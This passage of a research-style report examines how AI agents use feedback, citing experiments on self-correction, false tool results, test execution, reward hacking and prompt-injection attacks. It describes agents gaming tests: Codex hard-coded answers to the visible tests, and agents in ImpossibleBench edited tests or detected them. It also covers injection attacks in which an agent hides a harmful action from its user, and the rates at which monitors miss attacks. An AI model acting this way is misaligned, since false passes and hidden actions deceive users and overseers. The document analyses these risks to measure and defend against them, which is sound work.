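The measured time savings are about half the theoretical maximum, because guessing takes time and a correct guess saves little when the next move is easy. Going from one guess to three saves another 8% of the time but triples the extra tokens. When Ye and colleagues pursued only guesses that seemed more than 50% likely to be right, they used fewer extra tokens than with any fixed number of guesses and saved more time than by always making one or two.

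Guessing several steps ahead saves more time but can change the result. In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents*, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a small model carry out a chain of actions on a separate copy of the environment. If the main model then chooses the same first action, the harness accepts the rest of the chain too. This cut the running time by 19% on telecom tasks from τ-bench's successor, with no overall loss of accuracy. On AppWorld, a test with simulated everyday apps, it cut the time by 45%, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks. Part of the speedup comes from letting the weaker model, rather than the main one, choose the later actions in an accepted chain.

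All of these methods must be able to discard a wrong guess. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a harness that runs guessed actions in a temporary layer over the real files and shows the main model only the results that pass a check. *AOSpec* (2026) uses sandboxes that can reverse changes to files and running programs, and excludes any action whose effects they can't contain.

A payment is such an action. The shop's harness could guess that a refund will be needed, look up the water bottle's order, work out the saving on the exchange and fill in a refund form, but it couldn't safely send the money. At the success rates measured on τ-bench, well over half of such guesses would be wrong. Ye and colleagues warn against guessing when an action deletes records or places orders, though they would allow it if a later step such as a refund could repair the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi, whose standard is stricter,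 would class such a repair as compensation, and the customer may already have acted on the error. Even a guessed web search can do harm if it contains private details, because the search company keeps the query after the harness discards the result.

Like batching, guessing does little about the twenty minutes an employee may take to approve the refund.

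## Experiments that change or withhold feedback

Operators accept the cost and delay of an agent's loop because they expect the agent to make fewer mistakes when it sees the effect of each action. Several experiments test this by changing only the feedback and keeping the agent and its tasks the same.

### Can a model correct itself?

ReAct (2022), a design that many later agents follow, has a model alternate between reasoning and actions such as a web search. Reflexion (2023) also has the agent write down what went wrong after a failed attempt and read the note before trying again. Both papers reported gains, and Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, credit them with helping to establish the value of repeated feedback. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models often failed to correct their reasoning when they had only their own answers and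 no outside information.

Reviewing an answer can also do harm, because the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let f be the share of answers that are wrong at first, r the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

f × r − (1 − f) × d.

If review corrects a share r of wrong answers and changes a share d of right answers to wrong ones, it helps a model that gets half its answers wrong whenever r is larger than d. If only 10% are wrong, r has to be more than nine times d, so the same kind of review can help a weak model and hurt a strong one. Strong models may also have a lower r. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites research by Li (2026) in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones, whose remaining errors were deeper.

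Some later results are more favorable to self-review. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found gains both with and without outside sources, but the gains were more consistent with them. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect varies by task and may depend partly on whether the model can check its answer against explicit constraints. Tacke, Busch and colleagues gave a reviewer such constraints in *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (2026). One agent wrote mathematical models of how materials such as rubber deform, and a second agent checked each one against nine named physical laws. Adding the second agent raised the share of valid results from 90% to 95% with Claude Opus 4.7 and from 47% to 60% with Kimi K2.5.

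However, a review can't supply a fact the model doesn't have, such as whether the shop has already refunded the water bottle. The agent has to look that up in the order record, and the record has to be correct.

### True, false and missing evidence

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent performs when its search results are wrong or missing. They gave the agent up to eight steps to answer questions by searching a small encyclopedia. They kept the prompt, tools and settings fixed and changed only the search results. The agent received faithful results in one condition and results from the wrong pages in another. In the third, it received no evidence and had to rely on the model's existing knowledge.

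Most of the questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from more than one page. Its F1 score measures how much the words of the agent's answer overlap with those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. In FEVER, the agent judges whether a claim is true. A smaller trial used arithmetic problems and a calculator, whose false results were off by about 10%.

| Task and model | True results | No results | False results |
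|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 52% | 14% |

The middle column gives the agent's score with the search tool switched off, a baseline for testing whether false results are worse than no results. For Qwen on HotpotQA, true results raise that score by 22.5 points and false ones lower it by 17.6, so the agent does worse with a misleading tool than with no tool.

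The scores also show how trustworthy a tool has to be. Suppose the search tool returns false results throughout a share m of tasks and true results in the rest. For Qwen, the tool is worth having if

44.8 × (1 − m) + 4.7 × m > 22.3,

which holds as long as m is below 56%. For Llama, which could answer almost nothing unaided, the limit is 93%. For GPT-4o it is only 21%. The more a model can do without a tool, the more reliable the tool must be to improve on it.

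Even plausible false results did damage. When every search returned wrong pages on a related topic, Qwen's score fell by 35.3 points to 9.5. It fell by only 5.7 points, to 39.1, when the first search was misleading but later ones returned true evidence. In a separate test, however, corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of the total damage to Qwen. GPT-4o's performance suffered much less from one corrupted result, but it also collapsed when the corruption continued.

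Some of the collapse may come from agents running out of steps rather than accepting false evidence. When given false results, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, which suggests that it often kept searching to the end. Qwen hedged more when its evidence was bad, but runs with more hedging in the first step tended to fail.

Zhang and colleagues tried two simple repairs. Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable helped only slightly. They also had the harness repeat each query and accept a result only if the answers agreed. For Qwen, at a high level of corruption, this check rejected nearly all the false results, but the improvement was limited because the agent then had to answer from memory. For Llama, whose memory was much less useful, the check made things worse. The shop's agent has the same problem as Llama, because no model has memorised the customer's order.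 If the agent has reason to distrust the database, it should hand the request to an employee.

All three models date from 2024, so these effect sizes are a poor guide to current agents. The experimental design would work just as well with newer models, and it tests a tool better than the usual comparison, in which the tool always works.

### What an error message should contain

Accurate feedback can still be of little use. Ray and Goyal generated 50 text adventure games, each with three rooms, four objects and a goal two steps away. The model submitted a plan of up to four commands. If the game rejected a command, the model received feedback and could submit a new plan, for at most four queries in total.

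In one game, Qwen's plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The second command failed because the chest was already open. The simplest feedback described this command only as "not admissible in the current game state". A fuller version included the failed command and its position. The fullest also listed up to 12 commands that would have been valid at that point, including one to take the spork from the chest. With that list, Qwen's next plan won the game.

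| Feedback after a failed plan | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rejection | 14 | 8 |
| Position and failed command | 18 | 9 |
| The same plus valid alternatives, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |
| The same plus valid alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |

The list of alternatives accounts for 18 of the 22 extra games that Qwen won and 20 of Llama's 21. The models won almost the same number of games whether the information came as prose or in labelled fields, though they needed somewhat fewer queries with labelled fields.

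More attempts did not make up for less informative feedback. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen won four and Llama won two when they received only bare rejections, whether they had four, six or eight queries. With full feedback and eight queries, Qwen won 12 and Llama won 11. This fits the OSWorld experiment, where retries helped more when a simulated user explained what was wrong.

This kind of feedback suits the games unusually well because the goal is only two steps away, so a list of 12 valid commands will often include a winning one. A shop can do something similar for some errors. When the agent tries to pay a refund to an unknown card, the database could return the cards on the customer's profile instead of just saying "payment not found". But the database can't list the right answer to a complaint, and a valid card may still be the wrong one for the refund.

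Two studies in other settings also support giving models specific feedback. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models design vehicles and catapults in a physics simulator. A bare score helped less than a description of what the machine had done, because a score could rank two designs but often didn't show which part had caused the failure. In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a program to check plans for stacking blocks and turn each error into an instruction. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 35.5% to 69.5%. Part of that gain may come from having up to five rounds of correction, since the comparison group had only one attempt. When the experimenters replaced the words for blocks and moves with arbitrary symbols, the same feedback raised GPT-4o's success rate only from 0%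 to 3.8%, because precise error messages were of little use when the model couldn't follow the rules they referred to.

No style of feedback can help with a fault that the checks miss. Ray and Goyal also gave Qwen 15 short programming exercises. They let the harness run one visible test per exercise and kept the full set of tests for the final score. Qwen's first answer passed the visible test every time, so the harness had no faults to report, but one of the 15 answers was wrong.

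### Do programming agents need to run their code?

Feedback should help most in programming, since an agent can run its code and see whether it works. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared three agents with and without the ability to execute the project's code on 200 SWE-bench tasks, half from the Verified set and half from the Lite set. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode with a small open model. Agents in both conditions could read and edit every file.

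| Agent and test set | Solved without execution | Solved with execution | Tokens saved without execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 64% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 67% | 62% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 73% | 14% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 6% | 26% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 14% | 68% |

The average difference for the two commercial agents was 1.25 percentage points. Claude Code finished in about half the time without execution. None of the differences in success was statistically significant, but with 100 tasks per comparison, only Codex's result on Verified was precise enough to rule out a difference of five points. The experimenters enforced the ban on execution only by instructing the agents and leaving out the software that the projects depend on, and Claude Code sometimes ran tests anyway. When they blocked the test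 commands in the harness, Claude Code solved 63% of the Verified tasks, four points fewer than with free execution.

One reason for the small effect is that the commercial agents rarely needed help finding the fault. On tasks they solved both with and without execution, they edited a correct file at least 95% of the time in each condition. A second reason is that their own tests often checked the wrong thing. When an agent failed a task in both conditions and had tested its repair, its tests passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex.

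Memorization may be a third reason. The fixes for SWE-bench's bugs are public, so a model may have seen the correct one in training and have no need to test it. Lin and colleagues argue against this because the small open model finished training before SWE-bench Verified came out, but this is weak evidence, since the projects had published their fixes before that release. They also note that agents usually wrote different fixes in the two conditions, which rules out word-for-word recall as the main explanation. Still, execution could matter more on new code than these results suggest.

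OpenCode's best results, 14% and 17%, came when its prompt allowed only one test run, but it ignored that limit. It attempted about 13 test runs per Lite task with the limit and 11 without it. This makes it doubtful that the limit helped by keeping test output from crowding a small model's context window, as Lin and colleagues suggest. The wording of the prompt must have affected the agent in some other way.

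In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied whether agents wrote new test files. By default, GPT-5.2 wrote them on 2.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and solved 71.8% of all the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The researchers then asked two models to write more tests and two to write none.

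| Model | Request | Tasks solved, of 500 | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359, unchanged | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 to 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 317 to 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 300 to 291 | −33% |

GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it newly solved 27 tasks and newly failed 27 others. Together these are 11% of the tasks. Identical runs of the most consistent agents disagree on almost as large a share, so much of the change may be chance. Each model ran only once per condition. The results for Kimi and DeepSeek are compatible with no loss, but also with a loss of around six percentage points, which many software companies would consider too large to accept in exchange for cheaper runs.

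The tests contributed so little partly because agents printed values far more often than they compared them with the right answer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, averaged about 20 printed values and five checks per task. A printed value can be informative, but only if the model detects that it is wrong.

Agents seem to do better when they work out the right answer before testing. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a harness that makes the model reason through inputs and expected outputs before it writes a test. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a related set of tasks, this step raised the share solved from 61% to 68%. Both versions wrote and ran tests, so the gain came from the added reasoning.

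Tests can also fail to check whether a change achieves its purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that only 11% of the changes agents submitted to make software faster came with a speed test. The researchers re-ran 30 accepted changes, and 18 delivered the improvement. Nearly half altered the program's behaviour on inputs that the accompanying tests did not cover.

### Passing the test without doing the task

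An agent that keeps working until its tests pass will eventually find a way to pass them, but it may not be the way its user intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating system. The agent could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests used the same features in combination. For example, a database had to join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups in a single query. The paper measures reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

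All the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests. The gap tended to be wider for larger programs, and among the worst tenth of runs it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. But program size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

In the most blatant example, Codex was asked to write a compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up each answer. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that chose between versions kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher, so feedback made the final product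 worse in this case.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. Calling that "reward hacking" is misleading, since a programmer who was honestly trying could make the same mistake. Weaker models had larger gaps, which also suggests a lack of skill more than a search for loopholes. Whether the cause is a trick or a mistake, the user gets a clean test report for a broken program.

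When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of features used together, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. But the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolates cheating more cleanly. It altered tests so that they contradicted the written instructions, and told agents to follow the instructions. An agent that does so must fail the tests. GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks that had a contradictory check added. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the result it required. More capable models generally cheated more on these tasks, the reverse of the pattern in *SpecBench*. Both results can be right, because skill helps a model both to build a large program and to find a way around an impossible test.

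Allowing several submissions, with feedback on each failure, raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. Whether the feedback does more good than harm depends on how many real tasks have faulty tests. If a false pass does as much harm as a genuine pass does good, the feedback is beneficial overall as long as fewer than three in eight tasks have faulty tests. If a false pass is ten times as harmful, the limit falls to about one in 18.

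Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. A remedy with fewer drawbacks was to let the agent stop and report that a task seemed impossible. This cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. These are 2025 models, and current ones may have quite different rates. The remedy still makes sense for a shop. If an agent can't satisfy both the customer and the returns policy, and can't pass the request on, it may look for a refund that the database happens to accept.

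### When feedback helps

The formula for self-review also applies to feedback from outside, and it shows what good feedback needs. The share of errors that feedback repairs, r, is the product of three shares:

r = share of errors it reveals × share of those the agent can then fix × share of those that are still reversible.

The share of correct actions that feedback spoils, d, is the share it wrongly reports as errors multiplied by the share of those that the agent then changes for the worse.

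Suppose that 10% of an agent's actions are wrong, feedback reveals 80% of these errors, and the agent can fix 70% of the errors revealed if they are still reversible. If all of them are, the agent repairs 5.6 of every 100 actions. If the feedback also flags 10% of the correct actions as wrong, and the agent spoils half of those, it loses 4.5 correct actions and the net gain is only 1.1. If half of the errors have become irreversible by the time the feedback arrives, the net result is a loss of 1.7. With the same feedback, a better agent that gets only 5% of its actions wrong would have a net loss of about two actions in 100, even if every error were reversible.

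For the refund, this gives five conditions:

| Feedback should be | What that requires in the shop |
|---|---|
| True | The database returns this customer's order, and no attacker has planted text in it |
| Specific | An error message identifies the wrong field and, where possible, the valid values |
| Relevant to the failure | Software checks that the customer confirmed the return, as well as that the card exists |
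| Timely | The agent learns of a mistake before it bases further steps on it |
| Early enough to undo the action | The check finishes before the money leaves |

The experiments support the first three conditions much better than the last two. The only direct evidence on timing is the HotpotQA test in which true results followed a false one, and no action in that test had lasting effects. In the text games, every new plan began from a fresh copy of the game, and programming agents worked on copies of the software, but an agent that has made a payment cannot start over in this way.

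The shop can avoid part of this problem by giving the agent feedback before it acts. Before paying a refund, the harness can look up the order and return a preview showing the amount, the card, the items and any rule the refund would break. If the preview is wrong, correcting it takes one more query.

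## Experiments that attack agents

A preview protects the shop only if the text it is based on is trustworthy, and some of what an agent reads comes from people who want to misuse the agent. Attack tests estimate how often such people succeed. The tester gives an agent an ordinary task, hides an attacker's instructions somewhere the agent will read them, and checks whether the agent carries them out. The resulting attack success rate depends on the agent, and at least as much on who wrote the attacks and what the tester counts as a success.

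### What counts as a success

In one of the 41 scenarios in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and wants the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

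A program first searches the agent's tool calls for the harmful one. A language model then grades the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that always include how well the reply hides the attack. The attack succeeds only if every grade is above 7. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 use both checks.

The published success rates count only harmful actions that the agent hid, so they are lower than the rates at which agents took those actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those, which gives a success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 hid only 24% of its harmful actions, so its success rate of 0.5% corresponds to such actions in about 2% of attempts. A shop loses the money from a false refund even if the agent mentions the refund in its reply, so the higher rates are the relevant ones for that kind of attack.

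The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, see the agent's response, and submit only the attacks they wanted judged. They made 271,588 distinct attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

The attackers also knew more than a real attacker usually would. They saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. The rates are an upper bound only with respect to what attackers know, because a more skilled attacker can push them far higher.

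### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has hosted two large competitions with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, which ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants elicited every target behaviour.

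Dividing successes by attempts gives a success rate of 3.4%. The paper reports an average of 12.7%, apparently because it divides by user sessions, each of which could include several attempts. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, and direct ones, typed into the chat, 5.7%. Participants chose which kind to use, so part of that gap may come from who used each kind and where. But OpenAI also found a large gap when it tested a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

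After the 2025 competition, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not taken part. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios.

The second competition, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, allowed only indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

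The lower rates are not a reliable measure of progress since 2025, because the second competition used different models and scenarios, counted attempts instead of sessions and required secrecy. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to fool. When the researchers later replayed successful attacks against Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it.

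Being more capable did little to protect a model from attack. Across the 13 models, scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with resistance to attack, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. The developer seemed to matter more, since the Claude and GPT models had the lowest attack success rates.

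### What a low rate means when attackers try again

A success rate of 0.5% sounds safe. But if each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%.

If each attack attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day.

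Real attempts, however, are not independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Repeated failures on one task suggest that it is hard to attack. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in the 2026 competition, an average of roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success, about 7 of the 37 scenarios would have had no successful attacks. The actual number was 24, although participants did not spread their attempts evenly and some of these scenarios may have attracted fewer.

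Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a cleaner example, because an automated attacker made exactly 200 attempts on each of 40 programming scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, 2.68% of its attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the attacker would be expected to succeed at least once in almost all 40 scenarios, but it did so in only 27. Against Claude Sonnet 5, 0.3% of its attempts succeeded, and it broke 7 scenarios when the same calculation predicts 18.

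Dependence can also help the attacker, who learns from each success. In the 2026 competition, one participant wrote a template that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker can practise on one model and then attack another. The 44 attacks in the researchers' collection that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models, with success rates from 44% to 81% depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on the weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

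When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks unchanged on the same model, many failed the second time. An operator who tests a known attack only once may therefore wrongly conclude that the agent resists it.

One successful attack can also affect later sessions, as happened with the false rule in OpenClaw's memory. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested attacks through the files where Claude Code and Codex keep standing instructions and notes. Outside text rarely made an agent overwrite those files, but malicious instructions already in them could influence both the current session and later ones. Users can add such instructions themselves by copying someone else's configuration from a public website.

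The independence formula is more accurate for a short series of different attacks. On a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions, the chance of beating Claude Opus 5 was 0.4% with one attack and 4.8% with 15, compared with the formula's prediction of about 6% for 15. The formula is much less reliable for hundreds of attempts on the same task, so testers should report how many tasks an attacker eventually broke as well as the average success rate.

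### The same models with a stronger attacker

The automated attacker in Anthropic's system card is Shade, a program from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains it on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer ones. In 2026 Gray Swan built a stronger version by training it longer and on more varied attacks. The card gives results for both versions on the same 40 scenarios, with reasoning switched on. The last column shows results when a detector also inspects tool results for hidden instructions before the model acts on them.

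| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

The stronger attacker multiplied the rate for Claude Opus 5 by 34. Opus 5 was more resistant than Fable 5.1 to the earlier attacker but less resistant to the stronger one. An operator who chose Opus 5 for its 2.68% rate against the earlier attacker would have known little about how it performs against a stronger one.

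Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a stress test, because it practises on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Few real attackers have either advantage. Neither the 91% nor the 2.68% is a forecast of real attacks.

The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly describe the older Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's software passes a request to that model when a cybersecurity filter flags it. The software passed on about 64% of requests in the stronger test. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none occurred in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. An operator who chooses a model for its resistance to attacks therefore also needs to know which model will answer.

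Attacks succeeded much less often on the Gray Swan benchmark, which uses about 1,800 fixed attacks and no adaptive attacker. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 1.0% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies ran the benchmark with different safeguards switched on, so the results for Fable 5.1 and Astra are only roughly comparable.

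Astra did better still on OpenAI's own indirect attacks, resisting 99.79% of them, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red, an automated attacker, generated these attacks, and OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra. The result therefore shows that the training worked against the kind of attack it used. The 8.5% on attacks from outside the company is better evidence of how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

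### Attacks on agents with real privileges

Most attack tests use simulated tools, but in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 122 working tools for managing cloud servers, databases, email and files, inside a sandbox the researchers could restore after each attack. They used a language model to help write 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious ones, and to give each malicious request a plausible justification. They then tested each model on 500 combinations of ordinary and malicious requests.

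Each of the four models ran as two kinds of agent, one that chose each step after seeing the previous result and one that wrote a complete plan first. Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against the step-by-step agents and 79.05% of the time against the planners.

| Model | Step by step | Plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
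| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |

Planning helped three of the four models, but far less than designs that fix an agent's plan in code. The plan here only guided the model, and nothing stopped the agent from adding a call the plan didn't include.

These rates are hard to reconcile with the 2026 competition, in which GPT-5 took the harmful action in at most 3% of attempts. Some of the difference arises because the competition's rate counts all participants' attempts, including clumsy ones. Zhang and colleagues don't describe how they judged whether an attack succeeded. Their study is good evidence that models will misuse real privileges when an instruction looks reasonable. It doesn't show whether more authority makes an agent easier to fool, because they didn't test the same agents with fewer privileges.

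The position of the malicious text may also matter. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, placed it in one of the first five tool results in 20 short tasks. The attack's success rate was 60% at the first position, 20% at the second, 10% at the third, and zero at the fourth and fifth. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Tool result with the attack | Runs that reached it, of 20 | Successful attacks | Success rate among runs that reached it |
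|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the fall came from agents finishing before they reached the attack. Each task needed only three tool calls, so the last two positions came after the point where an agent would normally finish. The rate also fell among runs that reached the attack, but there were too few of these to show that an agent becomes more resistant as it works. Rashidi suggests that cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped two-thirds of the successful attacks. That would be a poor defence for an agent that makes 50 tool calls, since an attacker could put the text in any later result.

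### The same attacks under different permissions

A more useful test for operators varies the permission mode and keeps the model and the attacks the same. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, did this in July 2026, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. Successful attacks would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post in which it argues for its own product.

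In Claude Code's auto mode, one safeguard scans tool results for malicious instructions and another allows or blocks each action. Codex has a similar mode, Auto-review, in which a second model reviews certain commands before they run. Trajectory Labs also tested both products without these checks.

| Model | With automatic checks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each | 0.09% on average |
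| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 42 times in 720 runs with Auto-review, about two-thirds fewer than the 137 successes with Full Access, the mode without checks. This is some of the best evidence that permissions affect security when the model stays the same. But Full Access also lifts limits on what the agent can reach, so the comparison can't show how much of the reduction came from the reviewer and how much from the agent's narrower authority.

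The Claude results can't show how much auto mode adds, because the attacks almost never worked without it. Their average success rate of 0.09% over three models is about two successes in 2,160 runs. The zeros are also less certain than 720 runs might suggest. If all the runs were independent, a true success rate of up to 0.4% would be compatible with no successes, at 95% confidence. If the ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would in effect be only 72 tests, and the limit would be about 4%.

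Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. It is unclear which company the tuning favoured. In the 2025 competition, models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, which would make such attacks more dangerous to newer Claude models than to GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic had good reason to fix the weaknesses of Opus 4.7 in its successors. The attacks did not adapt to the models being compared, and results from the stronger version of Shade show how much adaptation can matter. Anthropic adds that the tests left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

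Another test in the same post found gaps in auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work to see whether auto mode's check on actions would block them. The check missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use. Because the check missed some attacks, the zeros in the other test evidently also depended on the models' own resistance or on the choice of attacks.

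### Are destructive actions harder to trigger than leaks?

Zhang and colleagues found mixed evidence that agents become more careful as the stakes rise. Their agents sometimes asked for confirmation when a request threatened irreversible damage, and attacks that did less obvious harm, such as mislabelling unfinished tasks, succeeded most often. But averaged over the four models they tested, attacks that leaked data succeeded no more often than attacks that destroyed it.

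| Test | Leaks | Destructive or forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 competition, direct attacks | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| 2025 competition, indirect attacks | 29.8% | 36.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, step by step | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, plan first | 80.1% | 80.8% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, no injected attack | 14.1% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, no injected attack | 4.3% | 0.0% |

The competition's category covers every action the agent's rules forbade, not only destructive ones. Forbidden actions were harder to cause than leaks when the attacker was the user, but easier when the instructions came from outside material. In Rashidi's experiment, attacks that deleted data stopped working at the second tool result, while attacks that leaked files continued to the third, but the experiment had only four scenarios of each kind.

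The difference between how often agents leak data and how often they destroy it is clearest when nobody is attacking. OpenAI put two of its models in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted the harm they did. Both leaked data more often than they destroyed anything. This suggests that they have learned to be careful about deletion, but it doesn't show that they would stay careful if an attacker gave them a good reason to delete something.

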